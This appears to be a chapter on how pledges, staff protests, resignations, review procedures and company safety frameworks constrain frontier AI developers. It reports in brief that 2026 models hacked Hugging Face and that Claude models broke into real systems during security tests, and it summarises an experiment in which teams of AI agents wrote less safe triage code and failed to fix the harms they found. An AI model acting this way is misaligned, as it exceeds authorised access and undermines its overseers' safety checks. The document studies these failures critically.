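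In 2012, Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people were more honest when they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than at the bottom. Their evidence included the most famous field result on honesty pledges, which came from customers of a car insurance company who reported their mileage. The original team failed to reproduce the effect in larger experiments published in 2020. In 2021, outside researchers showed that the insurance data had been fabricated, and the journal retracted the paper. By then, organisations had spent years moving signature lines because of the paper.

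AI researchers have signed pledges with much higher stakes. In 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without human control. More than 2,000 people signed, including Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. They promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of these weapons.

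Like the best honesty oath, this pledge names a specific act. But it did not ask signers to report anything afterwards, and most AI researchers would never have built weapons anyway, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of its effect. In February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote Google's post announcing new AI principles that no longer ruled out work on weapons. This did not break his pledge, which covered only lethal autonomous weapons, but it shows that a narrow personal promise may do little to restrict the signer's company.

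An evaluator could compare how many signers and how many similar researchers who did not sign later joined weapons projects, especially among those who were offered high pay to do so.

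## Staff protests, resignations and disclosures

Codes and oaths are meant to change what developers are willing to do, but developers can also try to change their employer by protesting together, resigning publicly or disclosing what the company would prefer to keep private. An evaluator can judge these efforts by what employees demanded, what the company did in response, what it gave up by doing so and how long the response lasted.

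### Where the leverage comes from

Few people know how to train or test the most capable models, and every frontier developer wants to hire them. A company that loses one may lose months of work and strengthen a competitor. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days, but they were not demanding a safety measure.

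Scarcity also gives job candidates some influence, if Amodei is right that companies copy a responsible practice after losing a few recruits over it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this dynamic but argues that candidates who want to join Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever shows they would fit in, so its competitors may overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

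Employees also know things that outsiders don't, such as which of the tests listed in a system card the company cut short. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out. At present, outsiders would probably depend on an employee to tell them.

People listen to insiders, especially those who give up a well-paid job to speak. But a large audience does not oblige a company to act, and a single resignation rarely stops a project. Employees have the most power when many of them want the same thing and the company can't easily replace them all.

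### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology, and many of its employees learned of this only in early 2018. Over 4,000 employees eventually signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying they believed that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned.

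In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the next year. A week later Pichai published AI principles in which Google promised not to build weapons or other technologies mainly intended to injure people. Employees did not get everything they had asked for. Google finished the contract, and Pichai wrote that it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

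The protest very probably caused Google's decision on Maven. Google had been pursuing military work until the letter, and Gizmodo reported that the head of the company's cloud business told employees the backlash had been terrible for Google. Few other interventions on AI companies have such a clear link between cause and effect.

Google lost little money by giving up the contract, which was reportedly worth about $9 million to it at first. Even the $250 million a year that some managers hoped for would have been less than 0.2% of the company's 2018 revenue. Adopting the principles may have cost Google more. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit them. It also lacked some of the required certifications, so it might have lost anyway.

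The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. Employees had changed what Google did, but not whether the military got the technology.

Google dropped its 2018 promise on weapons in February 2025, after six years and eight months, citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead. Employees were in a weaker position by then. Google had cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in 2024 it had fired dozens of workers after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Management could rewrite the 2018 principles because they were company policy, and the protesters had won no say in later changes. Protesters who want a lasting result would need to ask for some control over changes, such as a rule that the policy can't be weakened without a staff vote or an outside body's approval.

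### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's employees won a different kind of concession in 2024. The company paid its staff partly in equity, a share in its future value. In May, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, had refused to sign, although he said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

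Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take the equity back. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company.

The concession cost OpenAI little money, since the company said it had never taken anyone's vested equity. But it mattered for safety because the old terms had silenced the people who knew most about the company's practices. Anthropic seems to have followed OpenAI's example. In July 2024 one of its co-founders, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses, and said that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

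The demand was hard to refuse because journalists had the documents, the terms looked bad to anyone considering a job at OpenAI, and every former employee could check whether the company had released them from the terms. OpenAI could also agree without delaying any product.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They called on AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

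OpenAI had already conceded most of the first request and pointed to an anonymous hotline it had set up. It later published its whistleblowing policy in full, and in 2025 the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that no other company it rated had done so. OpenAI did not agree to let staff publish confidential information as a last resort. That would have been a much larger concession, because employees would have decided for themselves when internal channels had failed.

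Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company in such a case is protecting its secrets or punishing employees for raising a warning. Some laws now protect certain disclosures, so employees no longer depend entirely on their employer's promises.

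### Pacing the Frontier

In the largest staff statement on AI safety, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They made no demands of the companies. They argued that the world may need the option to gain time, but that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.

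The signers wanted the option to pause or slow down to exist if it became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to do so immediately (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, went further in a personal comment, saying he would like the laboratories to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement, and OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed it, so it was hardly a protest against management. A company gives up nothing by agreeing that the government should develop tools. But an engineer who worries about the pace of development now knows that senior people at competing companies have publicly said the same thing, which may make it easier to raise the subject at work.

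The statement's effects are hard to measure because it followed a serious security incident. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face hack only the week before, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). On the day the statement came out, Altman suggested that it might be time to slow down, and he linked this to the hack.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the following weeks. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) attributes the pauses partly to concerns staff had expressed. But she also reports that the companies paused while they investigated the incidents, and that OpenAI began training a more powerful model on 28 August.

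The hacking seems to explain the companies' changes better than the statement does, because OpenAI's August measures were mostly about security and monitoring. If the statement had been the main cause, the companies might have worked on ways to slow down together, such as methods for checking each other's training runs. Staff pressure may still have made a pause easier to approve.

Mowshowitz's review shows that Amodei was still asking for legislation on pacing at the end of November. One obstacle, according to Benton, is that companies could currently face antitrust liability if they agreed with each other to hold back.

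The signers' leverage may also shrink if AI companies automate their research. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to doing so. A company whose models do most of its research will need fewer researchers, and losing those who object will do it less harm.

### The resignations of Coxon and Robinson

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Coxon wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He urged other researchers to call for different conditions and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

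His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Neither company immediately responded to the agency's request for comment. Some of his former colleagues agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

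In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) thinks this agreement explains why Coxon drew much more attention than Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 with a similar warning and reached about 6 million people. The agreement probably helped, since Coxon had joined Anthropic only that July and his colleagues could confirm what he described. But the summer's hacking incidents had also made his warning more believable, and the Wall Street Journal published an interview with him minutes before his first post.

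Anthropic said in its official reply, which paddo quotes from CBS, that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The day before that interview, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His essay came out four days after the resignation, but he wrote that he had come to this view over several months. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says the Hugging Face hack motivated the essay. Coxon may have influenced the essay's timing or tone, but it is hard to credit him with its position.

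Coxon and Amodei also wanted different things. Coxon raised the possibility of a ban on improving capabilities, while Amodei specified that pacing did not mean halting training. Paddo concluded on 13 September that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That was a fair judgement at the time, but in late November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause was costly, although it came twelve weeks after Coxon left and fell well short of a ban.

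David Robinson resigned from OpenAI on 3 October. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. He said this method guarantees occasional failures, which get bigger as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

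OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring of models, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). These measures may be useful, but most of them are further improvements to the safeguards. Robinson's complaint was about the pace of launches and the method of learning from failures, which these measures would leave largely unchanged.

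Five days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so the essay cannot have caused the cancellation. He may have argued internally for more caution before he left, but only OpenAI's records could show whether that affected the decision.

### What employers conceded

In these cases, companies gave way when the demand was narrow and required them to give up little. Google dropped a small contract, and OpenAI stopped enforcing terms that it said it had never used to take anyone's equity. No company accepted the broad demands that would have required it to give up much more, such as a ban on improving capabilities or safety practices modeled on a nuclear plant's. The main exception was Google's promise on weapons, which covered a whole line of business, but Google made it when that business was small and withdrew it when military work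 looked more attractive.

Despite this pattern, employees need not limit themselves to small demands. OpenAI gave up almost nothing by releasing former employees from their exit agreements, and the release made later warnings easier to give. A company also can't meet every demand alone. OpenAI could rewrite its own contracts in a week, but it could not stop a global race, so employees who want a slowdown also need competitors or governments to act.

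These cases are also the most famous, which probably makes staff pressure look more effective than it is. Journalists rarely hear about the engineer who complained to a manager and got nowhere. They also miss complaints that succeeded without publicity.

### Whether to leave or stay

Five days after Robinson's essay, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded employees to resign. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he argued that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because those efforts sometimes conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He acknowledged that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders, but he thought no company was prepared to build AI safely and did not expect governments to regulate in time.

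Many employees who stay also believe the work is dangerous. Benton describes former colleagues at Anthropic who feel trapped because they think less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Leaving is better for safety than staying only if it slows the company down or the person can do more good elsewhere.

How a resignation affects the company depends on the person's job. Coxon trained models, so his departure left Anthropic with fewer people doing that work, at least until it replaced him. When a safety researcher leaves, fewer people are looking for faults, and the company may launch on the same date with fewer tests. Bengio's argument is therefore stronger for people who make models more capable than for those who check them, unless the safety work mainly helps the company release models sooner.

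The risk of less careful replacements also depends on how scarce qualified staff are. If a company can quickly hire someone just as able and careful, it makes little difference whether an employee stays or leaves. If it can't, the departure hurts the company but may also hurt its safety work. After Leike and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, the company dissolved the team they had led, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Leike said the team had already been struggling to get computing power, so it might not have survived even if they had stayed.

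Departures can also leave the next internal objection with fewer supporters, because if the most worried employees go, those who remain will be less worried on average. Several researchers who left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Their company has at times held back for safety, but it also became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors, so the example can support either side of the dispute over whether leaving helps safety.

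Those who stay assume they can influence decisions, and sometimes they do. OpenAI's researchers, for example, voiced concerns before the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. At other times a company overrides them, as OpenAI did with the testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt wrong. Staying also does little good if people keep quiet. Bengio quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and put their heads down, trying only to make their own work as safe as possible.

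Bengio suggests working instead somewhere without shareholders, such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. However, he was recruiting for his own organisation. LawZero would also have to produce methods that the frontier developers adopt, or a safe system good enough to replace theirs, and it has not yet shown that it can do either.

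Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, which surveyed company safety policies and independently assesses risks from AI systems. He hopes to show there that outside checks are possible, which would change companies' incentives. An outside evaluator can publish findings that an employer might suppress, but it usually needs a company's permission to see unreleased models. METR's work therefore depends partly on people inside AI companies who are willing to give it access.

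Following both the safety researchers who resigned and those who stayed would give better evidence. For each resignation, an evaluator could find out how long the post stayed empty, whether the replacement ran as many tests, and whether any launch date changed. For those who stayed, the evaluator could count their objections and how often the company changed its plans as a result. Until someone collects these figures, an employee could apply a simpler test by asking for a specific change by a set date and deciding beforehand to leave if the company refuses.

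## Review procedures, checklists and red teams

A pre-release review makes objecting part of a company's normal procedure, whereas an employee who threatens to resign unless something changes is working against that procedure. The company assigns people to look for faults in a model and decides beforehand what will happen if they find one. Because a review changes how the whole team works, it should remain effective after the team's most worried member leaves.

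### From threat list to decision

Reviewers start with a threat list of whom the model could harm and how. The most important choice is who writes it, since the people who built a system may not see its dangers. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recommends a "pre-mortem", in which the team imagines that the release has ended in disaster and works out which decisions could have led to it.

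The reviewers then turn each threat into tests. They have to choose what to measure and which result counts as a failure, preferably before anyone has seen the results. A poor measure can hide a danger that is already on the list. Kroll and colleagues describe a healthcare algorithm whose developers were explicitly worried about bias but used the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs.

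Next, a red team attacks the model. The team is useful for finding threats that the threat list left out, so the company mainly has to decide how much freedom and time to give it. With a fixed script and two days, a red team is just running more tests. Kroll and colleagues complain that AI developers mostly use red teaming to probe for failures they already know about.

If reviewers report a problem only to the manager whose product is late, the company's leaders may never learn of it. Barkett and colleagues want companies to record each safety objection, answer it in writing and pass it to someone outside the chain of command under pressure to launch.

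Engineers then fix the faults. The reviewers, rather than the engineers, should judge whether a fix worked, by repeating the successful attack and trying variations on it.

Finally, when the company decides whether to release the model, it matters most who sets the deadline and who can overrule a finding. If the head of the product does both, the review is only advice. The company also has to choose what happens when the evidence is unclear. Before the Challenger launch, the engineers who urged caution had to prove that flying was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues propose reversing this burden of proof, so that a release requires positive evidence of safety and a separate person can stop it. Capability thresholds that trigger a pause settle part of the decision in advance.

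### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University gave its reviewers influence by tying their review to funding. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the first year of the Ethics and Society Review, which a large AI funding programme required before it would release a grant. Applicants wrote a short statement of the risks their project posed to society and how they would address them. At least two academics from different fields read each proposal and could ask for changes. The panel could recommend against funding, but the programme made the final decision.

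The panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported every proposal. For 26 of the small projects, the panel raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned, which is a good reason to let outsiders add to a threat list.

In a survey of the small projects, 58% of respondents said the review had influenced their design. Interviews with 16 researchers suggest a smaller effect so far. Four could name something concrete they had changed, including one who was reconsidering the whole project to put privacy first. Another six expected the review to shape their work later, and five reported no change. The last said the panel's advice concerned data the team had already collected, so even a review at the funding stage can come too late.

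These figures come from researchers' self-reports. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure how applicants thought about ethics beforehand, and a few applicants said they had chosen the programme because of the review. The survey excluded large projects, and a third of the small projects did not respond. No one compared the finished research with what the teams had promised.

Some of those promises were weak. One team was developing sensors to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to monitor staff. The panel approved the project after the team agreed to explain its privacy protections, and why they mattered, in all its papers. That may influence other researchers, but it would not stop an employer from using the sensors to monitor staff.

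Tying Stanford's review to funding brought in people who might not have volunteered. Among respondents whom the panel had not asked to revise anything, 37% said they would go through the review again only if they had to. A frontier developer could copy the method by withholding computing power from a large training run until the review is complete. But its reviewers would face more resistance than Stanford's, because a delay could lose the company customers.

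### Why a surgical checklist worked in one study and not in another

Hospitals count deaths, so medicine offers a better test of whether a review procedure changes results. In *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues studied eight hospitals around the world before and after they introduced a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization, and found that deaths fell by almost half. The checklist was meant to improve communication within the surgical team and make care more consistent.

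Many hospitals quickly adopted checklists. From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each hospital adopted its checklist with the three months after.

| | Eight hospitals | 101 Ontario hospitals |
|---|---|---|
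| Size of study | 7,688 patients | 215,711 operations |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so the checklists may have helped a little but did not come close to halving deaths.

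Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with, partly because about 60% of them went home the same day, but that can't explain much of the difference. Among patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate was 1.71% before the checklist, slightly higher than in the first study, and fell only to 1.58%.

A more likely explanation is that many teams did not use the checklist properly. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. In The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, doubts such figures. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients whose checklist was complete, although those patients may have been in less danger anyway. A nurse can also tick every box without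 the surgeon and anaesthetist talking to each other.

Training may matter too. Ontario did not require hospitals to train their surgical teams together, whereas most of the studies that found large benefits combined the checklist with team training or a broader safety programme. But training does not guarantee a benefit. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American programme with team training and coaching where the death rate was 0.9% before the programme and 1.0% after it.

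The first study may also have overestimated the effect. Staff often work more carefully when they know researchers are watching, and the study had no comparison group. Urbach and colleagues also had no comparison group, but they included nearly every hospital in the province, so enthusiastic volunteers could not skew their result.

*The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a study of all acute hospitals in Scotland that associated the checklist with a 36.6% relative reduction in surgical deaths. The study found no similar improvement in a comparison group of patients who did not have surgery. However, the checklist was part of a national safety programme, so other parts of the programme may explain some of the reduction.

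Together, these studies suggest that a checklist can help a team that uses it to talk through an operation, but that requiring one may achieve little on its own. An AI company that counted completed reviews could make Ontario's mistake, because its figures would look excellent even if no review had led anyone to change a model.

### Reviewers who cannot stop a launch

Technology companies have also written checklists for AI. Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 companies in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). Work on fairness at these companies often had no fixed process and depended on a few passionate individuals. The practitioners thought a checklist could give those individuals some backing if it fitted the team's existing work and the company's culture supported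 it.

Madaio and colleagues warn against imposing a checklist on people who had no part in writing it. Airline pilots used to skip or combine items they thought other checks covered, and so missed critical actions. Madaio and colleagues prefer the example of structural engineering, where checklists make sure the right people have met and discussed the risks. This approach suits AI better than a list of yes-or-no questions, since nobody knows all the dangers in advance.

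But a discussion has little effect if the reviewers have no power. The ethics workers interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* said product teams often consulted them only after training a model, when major changes would delay the launch. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team when it got in the way of a product. An intern had to show that the company would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by preventing it, but he never saw strong enough evidence of this. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams.

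Some reviewers got results by presenting a problem as one of product quality. This is sensible when a safer product is also a better one, but it leaves them without an argument when safety would delay the product or make it less profitable. One man left his company because he expected to be the one who had to tell a team to cancel a launch, without the seniority or protection to do it.

Most of the interviewees were ethics workers, who may blame a lack of authority when the problem was poor advice. Many others declined to take part, some because of confidentiality agreements, so the worst cases may be missing. Still, people at several companies made the same complaint.

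Managers could instead try to make staff feel safe raising problems. In *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (2026), Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that teams where people felt safe to speak tended to report better software. They found little evidence on which practices create that feeling or how long it lasts. Speaking up also does not help much if the listener is free to ignore it.

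### The week OpenAI spent testing GPT-4o

A deadline can rush a review, as it did with the tests of GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024. According to the Washington Post, a member of the team that tested the model for catastrophic risks said that they had been able to complete the tests in one week, but that this was not the best way to do them. OpenAI said it had not cut corners.

Both statements could be true. A week may be enough to run a set of tests, but it leaves little time to repair a serious fault and test the model again. If the reviewers had found such a fault, they would have had to ask for a delay just before the launch. OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card in August, almost three months after the release, so outsiders could not check the results at launch.

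In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days for some evaluations, compared with several months for earlier models. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests faster. This is plausible for fixed tests, but automation is less likely to shorten the time a red team needs to find an unfamiliar fault.

By 2026 the evidence was mixed. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch, so at least one review ended with the company giving up a release date. Yet Robinson resigned days later, partly over the pace of the company's launches. A more useful measure would be how many days before launch testers receive the final version of a model. Developers could publish that number in every system card.

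Outside reviewers still depend heavily on the companies they review. Barkett and colleagues point out that developers define, conduct and enforce the evaluations that are supposed to restrain them. They compare this to the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, where Boeing employees did much of the work for the US aviation regulator. They want outside evaluators whose access and funding do not depend on the developer.

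Anthropic has turned to embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company instead of receiving a nearly finished model shortly before launch. They could notice that the company had dropped a test and ask why. How much this helps depends on who chooses and pays them, whether they can publish their findings without the company's approval, and whether the company can remove them. Working closely with a company can also make evaluators too trusting. Decades of good relations with Boeing led its regulator to trust the company where it should have checked for itself, and managers at the regulator overruled their own engineers' concerns.

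### When risky releases cause no visible harm

No catastrophe followed the rushed tests of GPT-4o, which could make the next short review easier to justify. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the Challenger disaster. NASA engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. The managers who approved Challenger's last launch followed the procedures and believed it was safe.

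Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies work under the same conditions. The companies are under pressure to launch, and they treat past releases that caused no disaster as evidence that the next one will be safe. Safety researchers may know things that never reach the people who decide, and outside oversight is weak. A company could therefore complete every step of its review and still accept a little more risk with each release.

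Barkett and colleagues caution that "consistency is not proof". Staff departures and revised safety policies fit their theory, but they also fit a company that is learning from experience. They suggest checking whether policy changes follow new safety findings, which would point to learning, or a competitor's release, which would point to eroding standards. They leave this analysis to future research.

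Barkett and colleagues use three historical cases, all of which ended in serious accidents. They accept that such cases show how standards erode, but not how often this ends in failure. They also acknowledge that AI companies think about these dangers much more than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems. OpenAI treated odd behaviour as a reason to stop, but the company's models had hacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and a visible accident would be expected to interrupt a gradual decline in standards. If a company held back a model after a long period without accidents, that would be better evidence that its standards had held.

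This kind of erosion is easier to spot if reviewers judge each model against a written standard rather than against the previous release. A company that wants to relax the standard should have to record what new evidence justifies the change.

### Safety leads in teams of AI agents

AI agents now do much of the work of developing software, often in teams, so developers also have to decide which agent is responsible for safety. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents could not both catch nearly all the cases and stay within the cost limit. With three of the five Claude models tested, teams of nine agents wrote programs that caught 35 to 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than a single agent's programs did. Agents in teams were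 less likely to test the whole program or to fix the harm they found.

Having the AI agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead, with permission to change any part of the program, made most teams safer, but the results varied between models. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification worked most reliably. These results are not evidence about people, who also have to consider their careers and managers.

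## Company safety frameworks and decisions to pause

A reviewer who finds a fault in a model has a stronger case for holding it back if the company promised in advance to hold back any model with that fault. Safety frameworks are supposed to contain such promises for the gravest dangers. In 2026 Anthropic removed the best-known promise of this kind from its framework, OpenAI applied its strictest threshold for the first time, and both companies paused some of their work.

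### How a framework is meant to bind

A company should set its capability thresholds and the matching safeguards well before any model comes close to those thresholds, when no launch depends on them. One threshold might be the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The company then tests each new model during development. If the tests show that the model has crossed a threshold, or leave serious doubt, the company stops work on it until the safeguards are in place.

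Anthropic published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and calls the commitments in such frameworks "if-then" commitments (Anthropic, 2026). The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. One level, ASL-3, required classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, as well as stronger protection of model weights.

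Anthropic put ASL-3 safeguards into effect for some models in May 2025. It says its Responsible Scaling Policy pushed staff to build better classifiers by making these safeguards a condition of launch. This is plausible, because other teams have to make time for safeguards work when a launch depends on it. But Anthropic also found the burden reasonable, so this is weak evidence of what a company would do if the required safeguards were very burdensome.

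A company's control over its own safety framework limits how firmly the framework can bind it. The company usually writes the requirements, grades the tests and can amend the policy, and Anthropic's history has examples of all three.

In May 2025, the month ASL-3 took effect, Anthropic relaxed the ASL-3 security standard by changing a footnote so that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The earlier wording had exempted it from stopping only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic (2026) calls the change a minor revision in its version history.

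Anthropic found the test results harder to interpret than it had expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models also kept becoming available before such studies finished.

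When the evidence about a model is ambiguous, the interests of whoever grades it matter more. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report that Anthropic saw that its own policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like", and it published a report on the risk of sabotage despite its determination. Two weeks later it replaced that threshold with a higher one.

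Tests can also miss a danger. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

Anthropic (2026) lists nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. Some changes were sensible, since the company wrote the first version when its models could do little more than chat. Others are harder to judge, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a company is fixing a bad rule or avoiding an inconvenient one. In the first year, for example, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after the policy's three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. It argued that the shorter interval led to rushed tests, which may well be true.

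### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Williams and Freund point out that the policy always had an escape clause, though many people took the commitment to be binding. The original clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it. If another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, and would then press the US government to act.

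Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contained the promise. It instead separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits on its own to maintain ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. It now recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to keep state-backed hackers from stealing model weights, but says it cannot promise to do this alone.

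Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. It added that ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others to act, and that the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. Some of the higher safeguards might also be impossible for a single company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

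These are serious arguments, but Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while less careful competitors moved ahead. It therefore withdrew the promise before the promise had been tested.

Anthropic still commits to delaying development, but only in two situations, and it judges for itself whether they apply. The first is when it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. The second is when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. In both cases a careless competitor is unlikely to overtake it, so pausing has the fewest drawbacks.

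### Reports in place of a promise

In exchange, Anthropic took on a new duty to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks. The report goes further than a system card because Anthropic must assess the overall danger, explain why the benefits justify it, and disclose any departures from the safeguards it described in its last report. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because competitors are creating similar risks anyway, it has to say so, and its board must approve the report.

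The company also has to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals it expects to be difficult but achievable. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic publicly grades its progress. One goal was to build an internal method that would match all the participants in its reward programme for outsiders at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. A dated goal with a measurable result is much easier to check than a promise to keep risk acceptable, although here too Anthropic measured the result itself.

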